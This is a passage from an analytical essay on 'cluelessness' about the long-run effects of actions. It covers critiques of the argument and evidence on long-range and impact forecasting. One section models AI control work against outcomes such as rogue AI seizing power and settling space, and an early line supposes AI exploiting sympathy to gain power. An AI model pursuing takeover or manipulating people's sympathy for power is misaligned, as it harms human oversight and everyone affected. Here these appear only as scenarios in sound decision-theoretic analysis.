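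The *empirical premise* is that our understanding really is that coarse, because of *unawareness*. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and we understand the others only vaguely. For instance, "misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge range of worlds, some much worse than others. The considerations we know about may also be a biased sample, because people discover ideas through their interests, reading and friends, and they may be unable to detect the bias. DiGiovanni adds that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project. For example, someone who supports campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might change their mind when someone else suggests that dangerous AI systems could exploit people's sympathy to gain power. One could object that this story needs many unlikely steps, and that if people have searched hard for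 a better one and failed, this is some evidence that none exists.

From these premises, DiGiovanni concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. He thinks the actions are *incomparable* rather than equally good, so we should neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

### When the advantage is a range

DiGiovanni replaces a single expected value with a range, using a rule that philosophers call *maximality*. Under this rule, strategy A is preferable to strategy B only if its expected value is higher under every combination of probabilities and values that a reasonable person could adopt given the evidence. If A's advantage ranges from +1 to +9, A is preferable, but if it ranges from −3 to +5, neither strategy is.

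According to DiGiovanni, the second range's midpoint of +1 does not justify choosing A, because averaging the weightings brings back the arbitrary precision that the range was supposed to avoid. The evidence gives no reason to count each weighting equally.

DiGiovanni illustrates the difference between incomparable and equal with a call to pause AI development. Suppose you can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of extinction, although nearly 34,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter supporting one. The number of signatures then grows to 40,000. If you had thought both effects exactly equally likely, the extra signatures should make you favour the pause. DiGiovanni thinks they arguably shouldn't, because they are such weak evidence compared with everything you don't know. In the numerical example, adding 1 unit to A shifts the range from [−3, +5]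 to [−2, +6], which still gives no preference. People who think the extra signatures should make you favour the pause, even slightly, will prefer precise probabilities.

The rule applies to the range of the *difference*, not to the separate ranges of the two options. In the first example of paths A and B, the two ranges overlapped almost completely, yet A was 4 points better in every case and so wins under this rule. When A was a slowdown, its advantage was

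12 × P(hard) − 4 × P(easy)

If the evidence rules out no probabilities, A's expected advantage could be anywhere from −4 to +12, and neither path is preferable. If the evidence shows that "hard" has a probability of at least 25% and "easy" at most 60%, A's expected advantage is at least 12 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.6, so A is better. Evidence can therefore settle a comparison even when it only sets bounds on the probabilities.

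Under maximality, one unfavourable weighting is enough to block a preference, so much depends on which weightings count as admissible. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen had already used maximality against effective altruists' rankings of causes. He concluded that we lack a compelling decision theory that supports those rankings, is consistent with longtermism and takes the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

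### An example from AI safety

In his sequence, DiGiovanni tests the argument on work in AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have harmful aims. He sorts the long-term future into four outcomes and gives ranges, which he calls wild guesses, for how much the work changes each outcome's probability and how valuable each would be.

| Long-term outcome | Change in probability | Value |
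|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI locks in its values and settles space | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans do so | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans do so | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to +0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to +1.5 |

The work might raise the chance of a rogue AI takeover by speeding up AI development, making companies complacent or drawing people away from more useful projects. "Anything else" includes a war that prevents humans from settling space, and the value of that outcome depends partly on whether aliens would settle space instead.

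The net effect is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome. Suppose control work makes a rogue AI future 2 percentage points less likely and a benevolent human future 1 point more likely, with most of the remaining change going to "anything else". If a rogue AI future is worth 0.7 and a benevolent human one 2.0, the work does good:

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

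If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the result is −0.0122, so the same work does harm.

DiGiovanni also reverses the result by changing the assumptions about what the work achieves. In one pair of cases, the net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045, mainly because the work raises the risk of a rogue AI takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by that much. In another pair, the work makes a takeover 0.2 percentage points less likely. The net effect is positive (+0.0010) if a benevolent human future becomes more likely by the same amount, but slightly negative (−0.0003) if only a fifth of that probability shifts to a benevolent human future and the rest shifts to "anything else", which he values in this case at −0.2, below the rogue AI future's 0.1. If every combination in the table were admissible, the net effect would range from about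 −0.08 to +0.09.

The bad results depend on debatable assumptions. The first result requires that a future run by rogue AI is better than one run by benevolent humans. The last requires that whatever replaces the takeover is worse than the takeover. Someone who is sure that a rogue AI future is the worst of the four, and that control work makes it less likely without making any other outcome less likely, will always get a positive result. DiGiovanni thinks nobody is justified in being so sure. He asks whether humans would reflect more wisely than AI before locking in their values, and whether anyone can account for all the side effects of the research. People can use evidence to argue about these questions, which concern particular numbers in the table.

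### Objections

We always have to choose something, but as the walker at the fork showed, that doesn't supply a reason for one choice. Lewis makes a more promising reply. Forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, and he thinks the similar process of judging which actions are better should also beat chance. Even a small edge would be enough. If one of two options is better by 100 units, someone who picks the right one 51% of the time gains on average

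(0.51 × 100) − (0.49 × 100) = 2

units per choice.

DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth, because nobody has ever observed an action's total consequences and checked a guess against them. Success on near-term questions is some reason to trust our intuitions, but biases in which ideas occur to us are a reason not to, and he sees no clear way to weigh the two. If the success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 55%, the average gain ranges from −4 to +10, so maximality does not settle which option to choose.

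This answer works only if the range includes success rates below 50%, so DiGiovanni has to take seriously the possibility that careful people choose worse than a coin toss. A shared bias could cause this, but a lack of evidence that intuitions work isn't evidence that they mislead.

William MacAskill and Nate Soares think that if we don't know whether the effects we haven't thought of are good or bad, we should count them as zero on average and decide by the effects we can estimate. This is simple cluelessness on a larger scale. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction doesn't make the good and bad effects exactly symmetric. Each new consideration we discover should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's post, saw this as good news, because anyone who knows which way the estimate is biased can correct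 it. DiGiovanni answered that our evidence suggests several different corrections, and we can't tell from it what they add up to.

MacAskill and Soares's reply is most convincing for effects such as the identity of future children, where nothing distinguishes the options. It is less convincing for AI strategies, because people already know several reasons why a slowdown might backfire and several why it might help, and the two sets of reasons are not symmetrical.

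Some philosophers, including Caspar Hare (2010) and Tarsney and colleagues (2025) on DiGiovanni's list, object that incomparability conflicts with plausible principles about deferring to better-informed judgement. In a case like Hare's, a coin toss decides which of two prizes goes in which of two boxes, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. You can't rank the prizes, and a dollar isn't enough to make either preferable. If you could see inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, which suggests you have no reason to prefer one now. But the left box offers the same chance of each prize as the right one, plus a dollar, so it looks like the better gamble. The conflict doesn't arise for someone who can always rank the prizes.

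DiGiovanni answers that such principles don't establish which option has the better expected consequences on our actual evidence, or explain why. That is correct, so the principles can't show whether a slowdown is better than a race. They do show that accepting incomparability forces us to give up a principle that seemed safe. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) tries to use deference more constructively. It points out that DiGiovanni's normative premise is about a better-informed evaluator's verdict, and argues that we may reach that verdict without adding up the consequences. To rank two AI strategies this way, we would still need some sign of which one the evaluator would choose.

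Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions have the same limits. Nobody can model all the consequences of taking a job or list everything that might happen, yet people aren't clueless about such choices. DiGiovanni replies that comparisons fail only when they depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Eating a sandwich avoids this problem because we understand how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely. We lack such understanding and experience of an action's total effects on a future with superintelligent AI.

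If this reply is right, there is no sharp division between everyday choices and the distant future, and some decisions about AI will be easier than others. Forecasting how an outside audit will affect accidents over the next five years seems much closer to the sandwich example than forecasting who will control distant galaxies does.

A person's distant self-interest may be as hard to foresee as the good of the world, but few people would therefore walk into traffic without looking. In a 2019 discussion of Mogensen's paper, Max Daniel answered that a present preference not to be hit by a car is reason enough to look where one is going. On his view, common sense is unaffected because it never depended on distant effects. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) instead compares the argument for cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world. If we could believe only what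 we can prove to a sceptic, we would believe almost nothing. The comparison is weaker for AI strategies, because informed people disagree about them far more than about whether the external world exists.

### The 2026 critiques competition

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Entrants could challenge a particular premise, and Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes (PhilEvents, *CFP*). The competition drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, saw promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not significantly changed, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni made the argument and Mogensen had defended a similar one, so the judges' verdict is only modest evidence of its strength.

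Elliott Thornley won first place by accepting ranges of weightings and arguing that they still rule out some options. The invented numbers below show how.

| | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 10 |
| Half-measure | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between slowdown and race | 5 | 5 |

Neither the slowdown nor the race beats the half-measure under both weightings, so maximality can't rank it against either. But the coin toss does beat it under both weightings. Thornley concludes that we are justified in preferring the coin toss, and that DiGiovanni's conclusion is therefore false. He suggests discarding any option that isn't best under any weighting and choosing one that is uniquely best under some weighting.

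According to Aldred and Tremlett, one judge called the argument neat but thought that being best under a single weighting was very thin support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one weighting and terrible under another that recommends leaving to campaign for a pause. The judge also doubted that people could in practice identify which options to discard. Thornley's rule eliminates neither the slowdown nor the race in the table, so it can't settle the main dispute between them.

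Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality is too abrupt. It treats an advantage of −0.1 to +9 exactly like one of −3 to +5, because both ranges include negative values. Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) proposes that the justification for choosing one option over another comes in degrees. One of his formulas divides the distance between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If option B is fixed at 0 and option A runs from −3 to +5, the score is 1 / 4 = 0.25. If A runs from −0.1 to +9, the score is about 0.98, just below 1, the score at which the ranges stop overlapping. This fits the ordinary sense that some evidence is nearly conclusive. But the score depends on exactly where the ranges end, and a judge thought those boundaries were hopelessly fuzzy for the total effects of real actions.

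The other second-placed essay, by a writer using the name Impartial Partially, defends *bottom-up bracketing*. Under this method, we consider each person separately and judge whether the evidence shows that A or B is better for them. We then set aside the people for whom we can't tell and decide by the rest. If A clearly helps one person and we can't say how it affects anyone else, that person's interest is a reason to choose A. Aldred and Tremlett report that two judges had doubts about this method, because the result may depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet, and because a donation to fight malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which brings back the original problem.

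### What the simulated agents did

*The Learning Trap* (2026), a competition essay, uses three models to test how well simulated agents do if they accept that options are incomparable. The entrant disclosed using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to write the essay and its simulation code.

In the first model, an agent chooses among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. Trying a project gives noisy feedback about its value. Over 300 runs of 500 steps each, an agent with precise probabilities earned about 661 on average. An agent with ranges of probabilities that picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out earned about 670, which was not a statistically significant difference. A third agent had the same ranges but took the safe option unless some project was better under every probability in its ranges. It never tried a project, so it learned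 nothing and earned 0.

The second model has a single decision between two options, with evenly balanced evidence and no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, best guesses did no better than a coin toss. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

In the third model, an agent can keep earning 1 unit per step in a familiar area or explore an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new area turns out to be worth 2 units per step. Otherwise the agent loses about 51 units, including the step it wastes, and goes back. Over *T* steps, exploring is better if

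p × T > (1 − p) × 51

Exploring is the better choice if *p* is above about 84% when the agent has 10 steps, but 9% is enough when it has 500. An agent that knows only that *p* is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps. So an agent that can't compare individual acts may still be able to compare policies for learning.

DiGiovanni replied under the essay that he had never claimed inaction was the default. He also argued that exploring reveals some new considerations but perhaps not all those that determine whether an action is good, and that nobody knows how many steps remain. If *T* might be 10 or 500, an agent with such a wide range for *p* again can't tell whether exploring is better.

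The harmful result in the third model is also limited and reversible. A government that tries an AI regulation and later repeals it may be in a similar position. But if a global strategy leads to extinction or a permanent dictatorship, nobody can return to the familiar area, so the choice is closer to the single decision in the second model.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a contribution to the Forum's discussion, asks why even trying to learn more wouldn't be justified. DiGiovanni had pointed out that reflection could lead someone to attempt a project worse than what they would otherwise have done. The reply is that learning carries this risk in every field, and people still identify ways of learning that are better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that much more evidence and better theories might one day make some actions comparable, though he thinks these would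 be very hard to get.

### Other values and nearer effects

DiGiovanni's argument concerns the total consequences for everyone, everywhere, for all time, and it leaves other values in place. A government could still reject a strategy because it involves deceiving the public, or favour one out of compassion for people suffering now. It could also have a duty to its own citizens that doesn't depend on the welfare of beings in distant galaxies.

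If we may set aside the distant effects about which we are clueless, nearer effects may also provide reasons. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably favour projects with near-term benefits. Catastrophic AI risk would still matter, because an AI disaster in the next twenty years would kill people alive today. Someone who cares only about those people would have reason to prefer a strategy that made such a disaster less likely, even without knowing whether a future run by AI would be better or worse than one run by humans. They could mostly ignore the last two columns of uncertainty in DiGiovanni's example, which concern what fills the distant future and how much it is worth.

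But setting distant effects aside needs a justification. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) reports one judge's point that any plausible moral view must count consequences to some extent. If you can save either two drowning children or one, you should save the two, other things being equal. An account of why those consequences count must also explain why unknown effects centuries later don't still leave us clueless about what to do.

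Even over a short horizon of twenty years, evaluating a slowdown requires knowing whether it would make a disaster more or less likely. Philosophical arguments can't settle that, and whether forecasters can depends partly on how well people have predicted events over similar periods in the past.

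## The historical record of long-range forecasts

Many forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s were about the year 2000, so people can now compare them with what happened. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed such comparisons in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own work. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, found only a few, and commissioned another. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

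### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Much of the difficulty in checking old forecasts comes from vague wording. Anyone can check a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. But a 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another forecaster that year expected a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

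Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Few of the early forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies also lack a baseline from the same year, such as a poll or a trend line, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, a forecaster can get an excellent score by predicting only the obvious.

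Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, because even in the most prominent exercises he saw, nobody involved went back to check the results. Hardly any of the studies assigned methods at random, so they can't show whether one method did better because it was a better method or because its users had easier questions.

His last worry is whether these results apply to other forecasters. Researchers choose questions with clear answers and, where possible, a base rate. Open Philanthropy's staff write theirs quickly, often vaguely, and sometimes about events that have never happened. But many of the staff have trained in calibration, which few earlier forecasters had done. Questions about AI strategies resemble the staff's much more than the researchers'.

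The study that Muehlhauser commissioned didn't solve these problems. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which produced some strange verdicts. He advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

### Technology forecasts

That study was modeled on *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Shorter-range forecasts and those that used quantitative methods were more accurate. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so the errors don't suggest a general bias toward hype.

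The difference between predicting whether an event will happen and predicting when it will happen matters for AI, because the value of a five-year slowdown depends on when dangerous systems would arrive. Experts may have done well at predicting whether events would happen by choosing events that were bound to happen eventually. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the way Fye and colleagues estimated how well random guesses would have done, so it is hard to say how much skill any of the forecasting methods showed.

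In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. On average, the panel judged about 45% to be accurate. It gave high marks to satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate, though they could not explain why from their data.

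In an earlier review, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with probabilities that ranged up to about 83%, so the innovations on the first list should have had higher probabilities than that. Even if they gave each one just 83%, and 45% came true, their Brier score would be

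0.45 × (1 − 0.83)² + 0.55 × 0.83² = 0.39

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by always saying 50%. Such overconfidence can ruin a decision. Someone who believes a technology has an 83% chance of arriving, when the real figure is 45%, will choose wrongly whenever the break-even probability lies between the two.

Kahn and Wiener may still have known a good deal about the future. Being right about 45 of these innovations would be impressive if most experts in 1967 would have given each a 10% chance, but nobody asked experts for their estimates at the time.

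Cowen, who doubts that people can foresee AI's long-term results, once asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against choosing only people famous for having been right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to answer Cowen's question in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who thought a lot about technology but owed their fame to their fiction. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, scored the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years, and rated how far each one had departed from the conventional wisdom of its time.

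| Correct, of those Arb could score | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He concedes that he has no benchmark for what counts as "fine", and that readers have to judge the predictions for themselves.

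The percentages also depend on choices Arb made. They leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses. Counting those as wrong would lower Asimov's overall rate from 44% to 35%. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The difficulty ratings are guesses about what people used to find obvious, and Karnofsky objected when Arb lowered the rating of Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth.

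Dan Luu, a programmer, reached a much harsher verdict. He began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one he examined had a poor record. Some made predictions too vague to score. He found that Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86% accuracy for the same list of his predictions, so a futurist's record can depend more on the grader than on the predictions. Karnofsky cites other gradings of Kurzweil that fall in between. In those, about as many of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were true as false, but almost three times as many of his twenty-year predictions were false as true.

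Luu thinks the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and never seriously studied their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the American figure was about 0.2 years, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil made a similar mistake about computer chips by extending a curve that many engineers already expected to flatten. Quantitative methods did well in Fye and colleagues' study, but extrapolating a trend is unreliable when the forecaster doesn't know what drives it.

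Luu's better forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge (50% accurate) and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subjects deeply. But Luu picked them because he remembered them doing well, so the contrast is weak evidence about what makes a good forecaster. He also scores the economist Bryan Caplan 100% for accuracy. Caplan achieved this by betting against other people's rash predictions and mostly making very conservative ones of his own.

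Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they examined different forecasters and judged them by different standards. Karnofsky argues that forecasts about transformative AI would deserve serious attention even if they were only about as good as Asimov's, and he expects them to be better because people have put far more work into them.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

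Muehlhauser thought the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock asked political experts precise questions, had them answer with probabilities, and scored the answers. In 2015 he wrote that their accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", which people often repeat as evidence that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Most of the forecasts covered only three to five years.

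Tetlock had asked a few people to forecast further ahead, up to 25 years, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would officially declare itself one, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, force or negotiation would change particular borders. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. This gave 15 experts on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders.

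India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Some countries were on the list in both years, so the answer was "yes" to 5 of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years (12%). For borders, it was "yes" to 9 of 40 (23%). The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is the score of an imaginary forecaster who knows in advance how many events will happen but not where, and so gives every country the base rate.

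| | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: baseline | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores got worse with distance, partly because there are more events to miss in 25 years than in 5. Comparing each score with its baseline adjusts for this. The nuclear experts' error was about a third of the baseline at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, the experts' error was about two-thirds of the baseline at 5 and 10 years but nearly nine-tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage over the baseline.

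Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others, so they did not get their results by predicting danger everywhere. When they gave a declaration a probability above 50%, the experts were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes borders change. Predicting the results of an AI treaty requires both technical and political knowledge, so technical expertise alone may not be enough.

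Tetlock and colleagues say they gave the forecasters easy questions in a "placid period of history". They chose matters that change slowly and left out countries such as Iceland that nobody suspected of wanting a bomb. Other features of the study made the task harder. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their probabilities were zero.

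The experts' success also depends on very few events. The statistical test of their advantage uses 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but all the nuclear declarations came from three countries, two of them neighbours that tested within weeks of each other. In 1997, one expert wrote that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested nine years later. Skill is the natural explanation, but three events are too few to show how often such skill would work.

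When Tetlock and colleagues extend their curves to 100 years, the nuclear experts still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. This is a low standard for rare events. A forecaster who said "no" to every nuclear question would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the others on the combined 10- and 25-year forecasts (0.85 to 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody will ever know whether the true risk was 5% a year or almost nothing. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without an attack is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the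 absence of an attack over that period is only modest evidence that the people who worried less were right. The same would be true of 25 years without an AI disaster.

### From absolute forecasts to a choice between strategies

Nearly all these scores are for absolute forecasts, and no one scored the forecasters on what would have happened under a different policy.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two hypothetical forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it survives. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Their scores will be identical whatever happens, even though they disagree about both probabilities.

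Suppose a government is considering food aid that would guarantee the regime's survival and change nothing else. The first forecaster should expect the aid to raise the chance of a North Korean bomb from 18% to 90%, and the second should expect a rise only to 20%. They could easily disagree about whether to send it. The regime did survive and test a weapon, which favours the first forecaster's view, but only someone who had asked for the separate probabilities could see this.

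The nuclear experts' record is still some indirect evidence that forecasters can compare strategies. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions could reproduce most of the experts' forecasts, including whether alliances or treaties could calm a country's fears and whether sanctions or aid could make it give up its nuclear programme. Someone who answers those questions correctly knows something about which measures work. But an expert could also forecast well by noticing which governments were determined to have a bomb, without knowing what would stop them.

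Forecasters with a poor record may still compare strategies well, as in the example of the doctor and the kidney stones. John Vanston, a forecasting consultant, argues that decision makers often prevent what the best forecasts predict. The studies above would count those forecasts as errors.

Kahn and Wiener had doubts about using forecasts to choose policies. They wrote that one would ideally predict the future, change a policy and predict again, but that beyond five or ten years this chain was usually "very tenuous indeed". They thought planners could look further ahead on matters that depend on broad trends, such as pollution or the growth of cities, than on international relations, where a single event can change the whole situation. The forecasts of nuclear weapons are a partial exception, but they required knowing only which countries would build a bomb, not how any policy would change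 that. Testing forecasts of a policy's effects requires cases where researchers can observe what happens both with and without the policy, as in a randomised trial.

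## Experiments on forecasting distant events and the effects of choices

In a randomised trial of a job-training scheme, researchers draw lots to decide who gets the training, so the later difference in earnings between the two groups is the effect of the scheme. A prediction of that difference made beforehand is a causal forecast that can be scored. The economist David Rhys Bernard calls this an impact forecast, and he calls a forecast of what the world will look like a state forecast. In a funding request on the site Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, he pointed out that most research had tested only state forecasts, although people who want to improve the world need impact forecasts.

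### Long-run effects of programmes

Bernard chose seven trials that had measured effects at least five years later and asked people to predict the short-run and long-run results. The full study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Each participant assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects.

He scored the forecasts by absolute error, which is the distance between the middle of someone's range and the true effect, and by *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the person gave to the true effect. The log score therefore also depends on the width of the range. Suppose two people both expect an effect of 0.1 and the true effect is 0.3. Both have an absolute error of 0.2. But if the first person's range has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the second's has one of 0.2, their log scores are about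 −5.9 and +0.2, because the first person gave the true effect a much lower probability density.

In his report to Manifund, Bernard says that forecasters and academics both beat the public on either measure. Forecasters beat academics on the log score but not on absolute error, so they were better at judging how wrong they might be, and no better at naming the most likely effect. All three groups were overconfident. Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks, and giving people more information about the programme, its setting or good forecasting practice didn't help. (Bernard adds that he was himself overconfident about recruiting 30 experienced forecasters, and fell short.)

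Statistical methods also work less well at long range. The *surrogate index* method, for example, can estimate a schooling programme's effect on earnings at age 30 from its effects on early outcomes such as test scores, using other data on how those outcomes relate to later earnings. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine long-run trials in development economics and found that its estimates tended to be too low. In a separate test on Colombian cash transfers for education, the method worked well over five years but poorly over ten, when fewer useful measurements were available.

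Estimates that are too low can still rank programmes correctly. If programme A truly raises earnings by 10 and B by 8, and the method underestimates each by 3, A still ranks first. But if A works mainly through something that the early measurements don't capture, the method might underestimate A by 5 and B by only 1. Its estimates would then be 5 for A and 7 for B, wrongly putting B first. Judging AI rules by early signs, such as the number of audits, carries the same risk.

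How much should a large but uncertain long-run estimate count? In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard used trials to study predictions from 1 to 20 years ahead, and found that the noise in them grew gradually. For someone who starts out expecting no effect, the best estimate after seeing a prediction is

prediction × V / (V + N)

where *V* is the variance of that person's initial expectations and *N* is the variance of the noise. With *V* = 1, a short-run prediction of 2 with noise of 1 leads to an estimate of 1. A long-run prediction of 10 with noise of 19 leads to only 0.5. If noise grows fast enough, the programme with the more impressive distant promise deserves less credit for it.

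Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt discuss much longer periods in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an EA Forum essay that responds to the chapter, they think near-term forecasts can be informative but are fragile when people carry them into a different setting. The essay suggests weighing that loss of skill against the growth of the stakes. If skill decays at a rate *k* and the stakes grow at a rate *g*, an effect *h* years away counts in proportion to

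e^((g − k)h)

With *g* at 3% a year and *k* at 5%, an effect 50 years away counts for 37% as much as one now. If *k* is 2%, it counts for 165% as much. These rates are illustrations, and nobody has measured *k* for AI strategies. The formula also assumes that the forecaster has correctly predicted whether the effect is good or bad, since it can shrink a distant benefit toward zero but can't turn it into a harm.

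A reader of the essay raised the related worry that a causal chain of five steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of holding. The author replied that the steps often share causes, and that 33% is too low when they do. For example, if a slowdown depends on five agreements with the same government, one that keeps the first will probably keep the others.

### Direction, size and ranking

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested how often people correctly say which of two programmes will do more, which neither of Bernard's scores measures. He collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics, who predicted the results of seven large randomised experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on outcomes such as employment and Covid-19 vaccination. Of the individual experts, 65% identified the better of two competing policies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

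Combining many such judgements could make forecasts much more accurate. If each expert is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority view of 11 experts will be right about 85% of the time. But experts who have read the same books tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't remove those.

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a case where economists made the same mistake in predicting an experiment's results. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and recorded how many recipients contacted the owner.

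| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the exact return rate for the wallets with the most money. But they expected people to return those wallets slightly less often than empty ones, when people actually returned them 27 percentage points more often. The doctor treating kidney stones could compare two treatments without knowing how the patient would do, whereas the economists forecast one outcome exactly and still got the direction of the comparison wrong.

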